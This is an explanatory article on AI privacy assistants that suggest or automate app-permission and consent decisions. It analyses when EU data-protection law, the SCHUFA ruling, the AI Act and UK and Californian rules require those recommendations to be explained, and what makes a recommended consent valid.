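# Explaining AI Privacy Recommendations: What Data-Protection Law Requires People to Be Told

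## Privacy recommendations and how they are computed

A privacy recommendation is a software-generated suggestion about how a person should answer a request for access to her data or set a privacy control. The request may come from a phone app that would use the camera, a website that would store tracking cookies, or a household device with a microphone. The software is usually called a privacy assistant, and some assistants also carry out the choice. Researchers have been building them for more than a decade, mostly as prototypes. *The Future of Personalized Privacy Assistants*, which reports on two expert focus groups from 2023, notes that deployable assistants are not yet readily available on the market.

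In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most handling of information about people, and it sometimes requires a company to explain what its software did. Whether the company must explain a privacy recommendation depends a good deal on what the software produces and how it produces it.

The assistants respond primarily to the number of consent requests people receive. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, described this problem in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). People receive several requests a day, each needing a click or a swipe, and the Board warned of "click fatigue", in which repeated requests become less effective as warnings and people eventually stop reading them.

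Permission requests also contain little information. *SCOPE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 mainstream mobile apps and found that 15% of permission requests came with no explanation. Others used vague or technical wording, and many failed to disclose that third-party code built into the app would use the same access. Android's default screen only lists the access an app requests, according to *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), which recommends that every phone operating system require apps to justify their requests and explain the privacy consequences as well as the benefits. An assistant helps people deal with the number of requests, but it does less about the missing information unless it draws on sources other than the request.

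### Data subjects, controllers, permissions and consents

In a hypothetical case, a woman installs a weather app that asks for her location. A privacy assistant on her phone advises her to deny the request.

CNPD's *CHAPTER I*, the Luxembourg data-protection authority's copy of the GDPR's opening articles, defines the terms that apply to her. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, and the regulation lists location data among the things that can identify someone. The woman is the data subject, the person the data are about. The controller is whoever determines, alone or with others, the purposes and means of the processing. For the location data, that is presumably the company behind the weather app.

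The assistant also handles data about the woman, such as her earlier refusals. If the company that supplies the assistant decides why and how to use those data, it is a controller too, and it must explain its own processing but not the weather company's. The woman herself is unlikely to become a controller by using an assistant on her own phone, because the regulation excludes what a natural person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity".

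Profiling, under the same article, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, for example to predict their preferences or behaviour. An assistant that predicts whether this woman would want to refuse a request seems to fit that definition squarely, even if it is meant to help her. Morel and Fischer-Hübner (2023) point out in *Automating privacy decisions* that profiling people's privacy preferences can itself be privacy-sensitive.

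In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data. Under its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, data would not necessarily count as personal even if they could identify someone. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states rejected this change in the negotiating position they settled in October 2026. They accepted some exceptions to the consent rule for cookies, in line with the Commission's aim of limiting "consent fatigue". The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, so the existing definition stands for now.

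People often confuse two of the remaining terms, permission and consent. A permission is a technical switch in the phone's operating system, which blocks an app's access to sensors and stored data until the switch is on. Consent is an act with legal force, a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication that the data subject agrees to the processing of her data. When the woman taps "Allow", she turns on the switch, regardless of whether the company plans to use her location for a local forecast or sell it to advertisers.

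The French data-protection authority, CNIL, holds that app permissions cannot stand in for consent, mainly because users may not understand them well enough. CNIL's *Recommendation on mobile applications* (2025) says that users may struggle to understand the nature of the permissions apps request, which makes it hard for them to express a choice. *Do app permissions satisfy requirements for valid consent* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, reports CNIL's conclusion that app permissions lack the detail and granularity that valid consent needs.

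An app may also need a permission when consent is not its legal basis. Morel and Fischer-Hübner give the example of a banking app that forwards account details to make a transfer, where the legal basis can be the contract with the customer. Conversely, a visitor who accepts cookies on a website may give consent without granting any phone permission. In practice, one dialogue box sometimes serves as both permission and consent, and researchers do not always distinguish the two carefully.

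A privacy setting, the broadest of these terms, is any stored choice about data that stays in force until someone changes it. A permission is one kind. Some settings, such as phone permissions, restrict what the system can do, while others only express the user's preference. The browser signal "Do Not Track", for instance, told websites that the user did not want to be tracked, but no law required them to honor it and few did. A user who is advised to turn on such a setting may expect more protection than it provides.

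### Suggestions, defaults, automatic settings and agents

Assistants that compute the same thing can do very different things with the result.

The mildest output is a suggestion that the user confirms. The woman sees "Deny" as advice, and nothing happens until she taps. Morel and Fischer-Hübner call such arrangements semi-automated because they require an explicit action from the user every time. They include in this category the machine-learning assistants that predict suitable phone permissions for a user and offer to change the settings to match.

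A preselected default looks similar to a suggestion on the screen, but the software has already set the switch or ticked the option, and that choice takes effect unless the user changes it. Users seldom change their settings, so the direction of a default matters more than the direction of a suggestion. The GDPR requires systems to start from the protective option, which an assistant does when it preselects "Deny". An assistant that preselects agreement to a consent request conflicts with the Board's guidelines, which treat pre-ticked boxes as invalid consent.

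With an automatic setting, the software changes the permission itself. A research system for smartphones by Wijesekera and colleagues uses a person's past decisions and behaviour to predict what she would want. It grants or denies requests accordingly, and asks her only when the prediction is uncertain. The user may not learn of a particular decision until later, if at all.

An agent goes further and responds to other parties on the user's behalf. Tools that answer cookie banners are a common example. Firefox experimented with a feature that refused cookies wherever a site allowed it and, in one version, accepted them where the site offered no other choice. Morel and Fischer-Hübner class both automatic settings and agents as "fully automated". The distinction still matters, because an agent's answer to a controller can purport to be the user's consent, whereas a changed setting on her own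 phone only changes how the phone behaves. Morel and Fischer-Hübner read the GDPR as raising far fewer difficulties for software that refuses on the user's behalf than for software that agrees.

One product can produce several of these outputs. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, on phone permission requests. Their design measures the model's confidence in each answer so that the system can enforce confident answers and pass doubtful ones to the user.

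People's preferences for such tools seem to depend on how many requests they face. A 2024 survey by Marky and colleagues, which *The Future of Personalized Privacy Assistants* summarises, found that users generally preferred recommendations but switched to automatic decisions when there were too many requests. The experts and users in *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy* (2025), however, insisted that an assistant should not decide without the user's approval. They also wanted it to explain why it denies a request, and why it gives different answers to two companies with similar privacy statements.

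### What the systems learn from

Past choices are the most obvious data to base recommendations on. They record what a person did, which often differs from what she says she would do. Their weakness is that they can create a feedback loop. If an assistant learns from decisions it has steered, it will keep reinforcing them, including the ones she made in a hurry.

Engineers call a new user's lack of history the cold-start problem, and they usually address it with a questionnaire. Designers disagree about how much they can ask. One system asks each user 50 questions, while another looks for the smallest set that keeps its predictions accurate. LLMs can work from less structured input. In the study by Groschupp and colleagues, participants wrote a short statement in their own words, which could be a general attitude or a concrete rule such as sharing location only for navigation, and the model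 worked from that.

The third source is context, which covers where the user is, what time it is, who is with her and what she is doing. Designers often combine it with facts about the request, such as which app is asking, for what purpose, and how often the app uses the access it already has. Context affects how sensitive a piece of data is. For example, a user's location reveals little to an advertiser if she is at an office on a Wednesday, but it may disclose her religion if she is at a church on a Sunday morning.

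Privacy recommendations can also be based on other people's choices. Early phone assistants grouped users with similar preferences and drew up a typical profile for each group. They then matched each new user to the nearest profile and recommended its settings. Later systems used logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors to estimate a probability, or collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choice from the choices of people with similar records. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025), which traces this history, identifies a drawback: users have to upload their preferences and earlier decisions to a central entity for training, which is awkward when they installed the tool to share less.

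### Where they run

The privacy risk to the user depends on where the assistant computes its recommendations. If it runs on her phone, her profile stays under her control, but she has to protect the device against malware. If it runs on a company's server, she has to trust the company to guard her data, honour her rights over it and use it only for the recommendations.

Federated learning is a compromise between the two. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the model's numerical weights to a server, which averages them and returns the result. The raw data stay on the phone, but an attacker can sometimes work out from the weights whether a given person's data were used in training.

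Local computation need not reduce quality by much. Wijesekera and colleagues compared the options and reached almost 95% accuracy with a model that learned offline. Where the computation runs also affects who owes the user an explanation. A company that keeps her profile on its server is a much more obvious candidate for controller than a developer who ships a program and never sees her data.

### A worked example

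Suppose the woman's assistant uses logistic regression. The model starts from a fixed number and adds or subtracts points for each factor present to get a score for "deny". The case and all its numbers are invented.

| Factor | Points | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| The purpose is advertising | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| The location is precise | +0.8 | 0.5 |
| She has refused similar requests | +0.9 | 1.4 |
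| She uses the app daily | −0.4 | 1.0 |

All four factors hold, so the score is 1.0. A standard formula, the logistic function, turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability of "deny" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718…, and e^(−1) is about 0.37. The probability is therefore 1 / 1.37, or 0.73. The assistant recommends denial whenever the probability is above 0.5, which happens exactly when the score is above zero, so it recommends denial in this case.

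The starting value determines the assistant's recommendation when none of the four factors is present. The score would then be −1.5 and the probability of "deny" about 0.18, so the assistant would not advise the woman to refuse.

Developers normally fit the weights of such a model to people's past decisions, so the 0.73 estimates how likely someone like this woman is to choose "deny" in a situation like this one. It is easy to mistake this figure for the chance that the weather app will misuse her location. A person could reasonably want to know that chance and care little about what similar people would choose.

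Unlike the weights, the 0.5 threshold was chosen by a person. If it were 0.8, the same woman with the same score would see no recommendation to deny. The arithmetic also doesn't determine what the assistant does with the result. It could show the 0.73 as advice, preselect "Deny", switch the permission off, or send a refusal in her name.

### What researchers have built so far

A calculation this open is unusual. *AI-Driven Personalized Privacy Assistants* (Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner, 2025) is the first systematic review of the field. The researchers searched four scientific databases for technical proposals that use AI to personalise privacy decisions, then followed citations to and from the papers they found. The review covers 41 papers published from 2013 onwards.

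They sorted the models by whether a person can directly follow how they work. A small decision tree counts as transparent because a person can trace the path from question to answer. A neural network does not, and needs a separate method to explain its results afterwards. Eight papers used inherently transparent models, 14 used models that are not, and four mixed the two.

Those figures add up to 26, not 41, because they cover only classification models, the kind that sorts a request into "allow" or "deny". The eight probably understate how much of the field is open to inspection, since the review also describes six papers that use clustering and four that use hand-written or learned rules, and it discusses both under the heading of transparent techniques. But a model that an engineer can read does not in itself give the user an explanation, and only one of the 41 papers, by Löbner and colleagues,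 explicitly addresses explainability.

Legal considerations are nearly as rare, appearing in only four papers. One refers to the GDPR, one concedes that an automated answer to a permission request might not amount to consent, one claims compliance, and Löbner and colleagues derive the need for explanations from legal requirements. This is partly because of when and where the papers were written. Morel and colleagues count 17 papers that appeared before the GDPR took effect and only 13 with authors at European institutions. Evidence from users is also thin. Some 15 papers report a user study of their assistant (the article gives 16 in one place), and only two of those studies were rated as high quality.

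The review covers published research that met its criteria up to February 2025, so it is not a complete list of assistants. Only one system in it uses an LLM. Later that year, Groschupp and colleagues tested another LLM-based system, which gives a reason with every decision. They compared its answers with 14,682 permission decisions by smartphone users, covering 14 Android apps and six kinds of access. The model matched the majority's choice in up to 86% of cases, though its agreement with some individuals was as low as 27%. When participants who had disagreed with the personalised model saw its decision and reason, they preferred its decision to their own 49% of the time. The model may have accounted for something they had missed, or they may have been persuaded by a fluent reason. The figure alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

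*PrivacyAssist* (2026) describes another recent system, which compares the permissions an app holds on the phone with what the developer has declared in the app store and lists which of them match. The list gives users information about the app but doesn't explain how their own preferences affected any advice.

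## When the law requires a recommendation to be explained

Engineers who build privacy assistants, Löbner and colleagues among them, sometimes treat explanations as a legal requirement. The inference from the GDPR has more steps than such papers usually set out:

1. A controller processes personal data to make the recommendation.
2. The recommendation is a decision.
3. The decision is based solely on automated processing.
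4. It has legal effects for the person, or affects her in a similarly significant way.
5. Therefore Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h) of the GDPR require the controller to explain it.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 have almost the same wording but apply in different situations. Article 13 applies when a controller collects data from the person herself, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when she later asks for access. In each case, the controller must disclose any automated decision-making of the kind that Article 22 describes and, "at least in those cases", give meaningful information about the logic involved and about the significance and likely consequences for her.

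Steps 2 to 4 come from Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An exception makes the decision lawful, but the controller still has to explain it.

The first premise usually holds when a supplier runs the assistant on its own server, because the model uses data about the woman, such as her earlier refusals.

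A supplier could avoid having to explain its advice under the GDPR by giving everyone the same advice. Published advice that all users should refuse precise location to weather apps contains nothing about any particular user, so the GDPR gives no user a claim to an explanation of it. That changes once the software sends a list of a user's installed apps to a server, because the list relates to that user. A dating app or a prayer-times app on the list could reveal a good deal about them.

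### The SCHUFA judgment

Most of the difficulty comes from the word "decision", which the GDPR does not define. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, gave the word a wider meaning than it has in ordinary speech, where advice comes before a decision. Lawyers call the ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency whose scores were in dispute.

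A lender had turned down a loan applicant, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency for the data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because it only sent a probability to its customers, who decided whom to lend to.

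The CJEU rejected that argument. The referring German court had found that an insufficient score almost always led the bank to refuse the loan. The CJEU held that, on those facts, the agency made an automated decision when it produced the score, because a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand the logic from the agency. The lender generally could not supply it either, because lenders don't usually know how the agency calculates its scores. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, explains that this prohibition applies even if the individual never invokes it.

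### Users who always accept the advice

Suppose the woman with the weather app has accepted her assistant's suggestion 200 times in a row. The assistant's score then predicts her answer about as reliably as SCHUFA's score predicted a bank's decision. The concern about a gap in legal protection also applies, because only the supplier can explain how its model produced a 0.73 probability of "deny".

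There are good reasons to resist the comparison, though. The ruling in SCHUFA concerned a third party, the lender, which relied on the score in its contracts, and OQ bore the result. Someone who uses a privacy assistant to answer a permission request is relying on advice about herself. Article 22 protects people from being subject to decisions, and someone who follows advice about her own phone is not subject to one in any usual sense. She can also overrule the assistant with a tap, an option OQ did not have with the lender.

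A rule based on habit would also be awkward to apply. The same message would be a decision for a user who always follows it but advice for one who doesn't, and the supplier would owe an explanation only to the first. A court could look at average acceptance rates instead, but even a very high rate is ambiguous, since people also accept advice because they agree with it. A commentator on Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that the Court had relied on the referring court's description of how strongly lenders drew on the scores. A court ruling on an assistant would need comparable findings about its users.

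On balance, the comparison with SCHUFA fails for advice that a user reads and confirms, but it is much closer for an agent that answers a consent request on her behalf. The agent sends "accept" to the weather company, and the company starts to collect her data because of that answer. As in SCHUFA, a third party acts on an automated output, and the data subject is affected by the result.

The supplier could reply that the agent only carried out the woman's instructions. That is a good answer if she wrote the rule herself, such as "never share my location with advertisers", but a much weaker one if a model inferred her wishes from the choices of people with similar records.

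### Human involvement and significant effects

A decision is not solely automated if a human is meaningfully involved in it. Under the EU data-protection authorities' guidelines on automated decision-making, revised in 2018, that involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

The woman has full authority over her own phone, but her competence is more doubtful if she can't tell what the advice is based on. The guidelines' concern about token gestures is mainly with controllers that invent a human role, for example by having an employee rubber-stamp results about other people. Her tap is different, even if it is careless, because she is a data subject choosing for herself.

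Under SCHUFA, whether a decision is solely automated depends on the earlier question of what counts as the decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that the ruling applied even if people at the banks took part, since they followed the scores for almost all credit decisions. The Court could reach that result because it treated the score, which no person helps compute, as the decision. No person helps compute the 0.73 either, so the decision is solely automated if it is the recommendation, but not if it is the woman's own tap.

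Under the guidelines, a decision's significance depends on whether it seriously affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its impact lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Losing an automatic local forecast is trivial by comparison, because the woman can type in her city.

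Other permissions matter more. An assistant that refuses Bluetooth access to a glucose-monitoring app could silence an alarm that a person with diabetes depends on. The significance of a refusal varies from app to app, so a supplier cannot assess it once for the whole product.

Legal effects are rarer, but consent may have one. If an agent accepts a request, the company gains a legal ground for processing that it did not have before, while a refusal leaves its legal position unchanged. Acceptance is therefore more likely than refusal to fall under Article 22. However, consent that software gives on someone's behalf may be invalid and so have no legal effect. Even then, the company would start processing the person's data, and the practical effect on them could be significant.

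### "At least in those cases"

A supplier might owe an explanation even if its recommendation falls outside Article 22. The words "at least in those cases" set a minimum, which suggests the duty may go further. Recital 63, part of the GDPR's preamble, supports this reading because it describes a right to know the logic involved in any automatic processing of personal data, without limiting that right to Article 22. Article 13(2) also describes the information it lists as necessary for fair and transparent processing, and advice about privacy is arguably not very transparent if its recipient can't see what it is based on.

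On the other side, the provision starts with automated decision-making "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)", and everything after those words arguably applies only to that category. Recitals help to interpret an article but cannot create duties on their own. In their guidelines, the authorities take a middle position, treating the extra information as good practice outside Article 22 but requiring the controller always to tell people enough to make the processing fair.

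The CJEU's Dun & Bradstreet judgment of February 2025, another credit case, concerned what an explanation must contain and did not extend the duty to explain to ordinary advice. For now, the narrow reading is the safer account of what a supplier must do. An engineering paper can rely on the wider reading but should present it as a contested interpretation.

### Five kinds of assistant

The table applies these tests to the weather-app example and four variations on it. "Arguable" means that a competent lawyer could take either side.

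| Arrangement | Does a controller process her data? | Is the output a decision? | Is it solely automated? | Is the effect significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion that she confirms | Yes, if the supplier profiles her | Probably not | No, she decides | Seldom |
| Preselected default | Yes, if the supplier profiles her | Arguable | Arguable | Seldom |
| Automatic denial | Yes, if the supplier profiles her | Probably | Yes | Depends on the app |
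| Advice from the weather company | Yes, if it tailors the advice | Probably not | No, she decides | Depends on how it uses the data |
| Assistant that runs only on her phone | Often not | Depends on the output | Depends on the output | Depends on the app |

When an option is preselected, whether the woman takes part in the decision depends largely on when the choice takes effect. If the assistant sets the switch to "Deny" without showing her a screen, the software has decided and she can only reverse it later. If she must press "Continue" below a preselected "Deny", she has taken part, though perhaps without noticing.

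Of the cases in the table, automatic denial is most clearly a decision. The duty to explain it would remain even if the supplier argued that the woman delegated the choice by switching the feature on. Her contract or explicit consent would at most bring the decision within an exception in Article 22, and the duty still applies under those exceptions. The five-step argument usually fails here because the denial does not affect the person significantly enough. However, a supplier that cannot tell in advance which denials are harmless and which are dangerous would be wise to explain them all.

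Advice from the company that wants the data is more troubling. Suppose the weather app shows "Recommended: always allow" and picks the wording most likely to persuade this particular user. She may not realise that the recommendation serves the company's interests. She still makes the choice, so Article 22 probably does not apply. The objection to such advice comes from the GDPR's rules on fairness and valid consent.

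### An assistant that runs only on the phone

If the assistant keeps everything on the woman's phone, it may be hard to find anyone who owes her an explanation. The household exemption normally keeps her from being a controller, although the CJEU reads it narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014), the court held that a home security camera fell outside the exemption because it also filmed a public street. An assistant that learns from its owner's choices fits the exemption much more easily, even if it notes that a friend was with her when she made one. She could lose the exemption if she published those notes online.

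Her exemption does not protect the supplier. Recital 18 states that the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors who provide the means for household processing. But it is doubtful that the supplier is either one if it never sees the data.

The developer is arguably a controller because it chose what the model would learn from and how. In two 2018 judgments, about Facebook fan pages and door-to-door preaching by Jehovah's Witnesses, the CJEU held that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data. But the organisations in those cases stayed involved in the processing. The fan-page operator set the criteria for visitor statistics, and the religious community organised and encouraged the preaching. Someone who writes a program and has no further involvement is closer to the manufacturer of a tool, and Recital 78 only says that producers should be encouraged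 to take data protection into account.

The legal position changes if the program sends usage reports to the developer, or if it uses federated learning and uploads model weights that can be traced to a person. Otherwise, the design that discloses the least about the woman may also leave her with no legal right to an explanation. If developers of local assistants want users to understand the advice, they will probably have to explain it voluntarily.

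### Duties outside Article 22

A controller has other duties to the woman even if nothing it does counts as an automated decision. Article 5 requires it to process her data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and to be able to demonstrate that it does. Suppose a supplier's model rates apps more leniently when their makers pay the supplier. Hiding that from users would be hard to reconcile with the duty of fairness.

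Articles 13 and 14 require ordinary notice. The supplier must tell the woman who it is, why and on what legal basis it processes her data, who receives the data, how long it keeps them and what rights she has. Article 12 requires this information to be concise and in clear, plain language. In a proper notice for the weather-app assistant, the supplier would tell her that it uses her earlier answers to predict which requests she would want to refuse, but it would not have to tell her that her earlier refusals added 0.9 to the score for this request.

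Under Article 15 she can also get a copy of her personal data on request, which would normally include any profile the supplier has built about her. If the supplier has labelled her "privacy-cautious", she can find that out and dispute it, even if she has no right to the formula behind the label.

Article 25 also requires a controller to build data-protection principles into its systems, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the risks to people. Transparency is one of those principles, so one can reasonably argue that an assistant should have a built-in way of showing its reasons. But the duty is proportionate to cost and risk, and the controller can choose suitable measures. Article 25 supports explanations in general but does not entitle the woman to one about a particular recommendation.

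### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from the GDPR, regulates AI systems mainly by how risky their uses are. Two of its provisions look relevant to privacy assistants, but neither requires them to explain much.

Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. The law firm Cobalt confirms that these obligations have applied since 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reports in its *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) that providers of generative systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. An assistant that writes its advice with an LLM may therefore have to disclose that it is AI and mark its text, but it can do both without giving reasons for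 the advice.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right is wider than the GDPR's in one respect, since the decision need not be solely automated. But it covers only decisions that a deployer, meaning an organisation or person using the system professionally, bases on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

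Most privacy assistants are not on that list. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (which Article 86 excludes), but not advice on phone permissions. Profiling prevents a system already on the list from claiming an exemption as low-risk, but it does not put other systems on the list. And when the woman taps "Deny" on her own phone, no deployer has made a decision about her.

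If an employer evaluated its workers using an assistant's records of their privacy choices, it would be using the system for a purpose on the list, though such a product would be unusual. The supplier could not rely on having marketed the product as a privacy tool.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, the kind in Annex III, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those obligations, so it arguably applies already. But the article relies on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system and is unlikely to have much practical effect before the new date.

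### The proposed changes to Article 22

The Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI Omnibus and still under negotiation, would amend Article 22. The European Commission wanted to reword the article to state that solely automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions. It also wanted to clarify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

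The member states negotiate their position in the Council of the EU, where their drafts moved away from the more far-reaching change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the new structure for Article 22. In April, the Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the compromise text preserved both Article 22's prohibition and its "rights-based nature".

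The May draft by the Council of the EU (2026) keeps the clarification about contracts in a recital. A controller may automate a decision that a human could also have made, but should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. A further Council note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), recorded no changes to the article or the recital in the June text.

The member states settled their mandate on 21 October 2026, and talks await the European Parliament's position. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that Parliament faces more than 1,000 amendments. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), citing the news site netzpolitik.org, gives February 2027 as the likely date for that position. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026.

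Even if the June wording became law, it would make little difference to the five-step argument. It might help a supplier that sells automatic privacy choices to justify them as necessary for its contract with the customer, without getting their explicit consent. The wording would not clarify whether a suggestion counts as a decision.

The same package could reduce what some businesses must ordinarily tell people. Under the May draft, a controller could leave out certain information if it has a direct and clearly limited relationship with the person, handles little data in a simple, low-risk way, and has reasonable grounds to believe that the person already knows the information. The drafters had in mind a craftsman and his clients, or a sports club and its members. An assistant that builds a profile from every answer a user gives would be unlikely to qualify.

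### The United Kingdom and California

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. They allow significant automated decisions on most legal grounds unless the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health data. The controller must tell people about the decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

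The UK Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. A privacy assistant's output is often entirely profiling, so a user who habitually accepts its recommendations has a slightly stronger case under the UK Act than under the EU text. She would still have to show that the assistant, rather than she herself, had made a significant decision.

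California's limits are narrower and clearer. Its privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making technology cover tools that replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making, but only in financial and lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses that already use such tools must comply by 1 January 2027. They must then notify people before using the technology, let them opt out in many cases, and explain its logic and the outcome to anyone who asks. The rules don't cover a recommendation to deny a weather app access to location, even if the user always follows such recommendations.

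## What a person must know for a recommended consent to be valid

Advice that falls outside Article 22 may still need an explanation if a person acts on it by giving consent. Consent is one of six legal bases for processing personal data under the GDPR, and it is valid only if it is informed. If the weather company relies on consent and the woman did not know what she was agreeing to, the company has no legal basis for using her location, whether or not software made a decision about her.

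The duty to explain an automated decision would usually fall on the assistant's supplier, while the consent rules bind the company that asks for the data. The supplier can still affect whether the woman's consent is valid, because its software may help her understand the request or may lead her to agree without seeing the company's notice.

The rules also matter only when she says yes. A person doesn't have to be informed to refuse, so if the assistant advises "Deny" and she follows the advice, there is no consent that could be invalid. Suppose the weather company separately requests her precise location, this time to send her storm alerts. Without the advertising factor, the assistant's score falls from 1.0 to −0.2, and the probability of "deny" falls from 0.73 to about 0.45. If the assistant advises acceptance whenever that probability is below 0.5, it now recommends "Accept".

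### Explaining the request and explaining the recommendation

An explanation of the request covers who wants which of the woman's data, for what purpose and with what consequences, while an explanation of the recommendation covers why the assistant advises her to consent or refuse.

She can understand the company's request without understanding the assistant's recommendation, and vice versa. If she reads the notice carefully, she may learn that the company will record her position every ten minutes, pass it to a storm-warning firm abroad and delete it after a month. She would then understand the request well, but not why the assistant recommends accepting it. If the assistant instead showed her its whole calculation, from the starting value to the 0.45, she would know exactly how it arrived at "Accept", but not that her location leaves the country.

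The two explanations overlap a little, since the precision of the location is both a fact about the request and a factor in the score. A designer can therefore easily mistake one for the other. A message like "Recommended because you use this app every day" describes only the user, even though it looks like information about the request.

### Freely given and specific

In *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679*, the European Data Protection Board says consent is free only if the person has a real choice and can refuse without detriment. Article 7(4) of the GDPR specifically addresses services that require consent to processing they do not need. The Board's example is a photo-editing app that won't run unless users switch on GPS and accept behavioural advertising. Editing photos requires neither, so the users' consent is invalid.

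An assistant cannot make a defective consent request valid by recommending that the user accept it. If it advises "Accept" because the app will not open otherwise, that is fairly good evidence that the consent would be invalid, and the user would be better off knowing this.

The recommendation can itself interfere with a free choice. The Board counts deception as interference, along with any inappropriate pressure or influence that keeps people from exercising their free will. Ordinary advice is neither, but advice that looks neutral on the screen when the weather company has paid for it comes close to deception. Kortesniemi and Kremer (2018), in *Recommendations and Automation in the Consenting Process*, argue that recommendations are compatible with the GDPR if the user chooses the source and the source is truly impartial. They add that popular recommendations could change which options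 controllers offer. A company that expects most assistants to advise refusal has some reason to ask for less.

Consent is specific if it relates to a particular purpose. Under *Guidelines 05/2020*, a controller with several purposes must provide a separate opt-in for each. If a retailer uses a single request to ask customers for permission to email them and to share their details with other companies in its group, it gets valid consent for neither. So if a form combines storm alerts with advertising, an assistant should give a separate recommendation for each. If the form has only one button, the assistant should probably advise the person to refuse.

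Specificity also limits how far an assistant can reuse old answers. The Board describes a cable TV network whose subscribers agreed to film suggestions based on their viewing habits. The network needs new consent before it lets third parties target advertising with the same data. An assistant that has learned that a subscriber accepts this company's requests would not distinguish film suggestions from third-party advertising.

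### Informed

The Board lists six things a person must know, at a minimum, before she consents. The table applies them to the storm-alert request, whose details are invented, and compares them with the factors in the assistant's score.

| Required information | The storm-alert request | Does the score use it? |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's identity | The weather company, and the storm-warning firm if it relies on the same consent | No |
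| The purpose of each operation | Storm alerts | Only whether the purpose is advertising |
| The type of data | Precise location | Yes |
| The right to withdraw consent | She can withdraw at any time | No |
| Use for automated decisions based on explicit consent, where relevant | None | No |
| Risks of sending data to a country without an EU finding of adequate protection or suitable safeguards | Depends on where the storm-warning firm is | No |

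Even a perfect explanation of the calculation would therefore omit most of the items on the list. An assistant could fill the gaps by passing on the company's own information, if the company has supplied it.

The Board also wants wording that an average person can easily understand. It allows layered notices, in which a short first screen leads to more detail. But if the first layer omits the controller's identity or the purpose, the controller will find it hard to prove that consent was informed, unless it can show that the person opened the layer below. An assistant that reduces the controller's notice to "Accept (recommended)" creates much the same problem, even though the controller did not design that screen.

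The Board also describes a way to check whether people understand a consent text. A company shows the text to panels of customers, asks them in a questionnaire what they understood, and revises the text until the panels find it clear. A supplier could test its recommendations this way, for example by asking users who had just tapped "Accept" which companies would now receive their location.

### Unambiguous and open to withdrawal

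The leading case on what counts as a clear act of consent is the CJEU's *Planet49* (2019). Planet49, an online gaming company, ran a promotional lottery in Germany in 2013. The entry form had two checkboxes. To take part, people had to tick the first, which allowed sponsors to contact them. The second was already ticked and allowed cookies that tracked their browsing for advertising. A federation of German consumer organisations sued.

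The CJEU held that leaving the pre-ticked box ticked was not consent, because consent requires active behaviour. It also reasoned that nobody can establish objectively whether a person who left the box alone had agreed, had not read the text or had never noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter Planet49's lottery was not consent to cookies either, because a person can want to enter a lottery without agreeing to cookies. The Court did not decide whether a company may make entry conditional on consent to advertising, because the German court had not asked.

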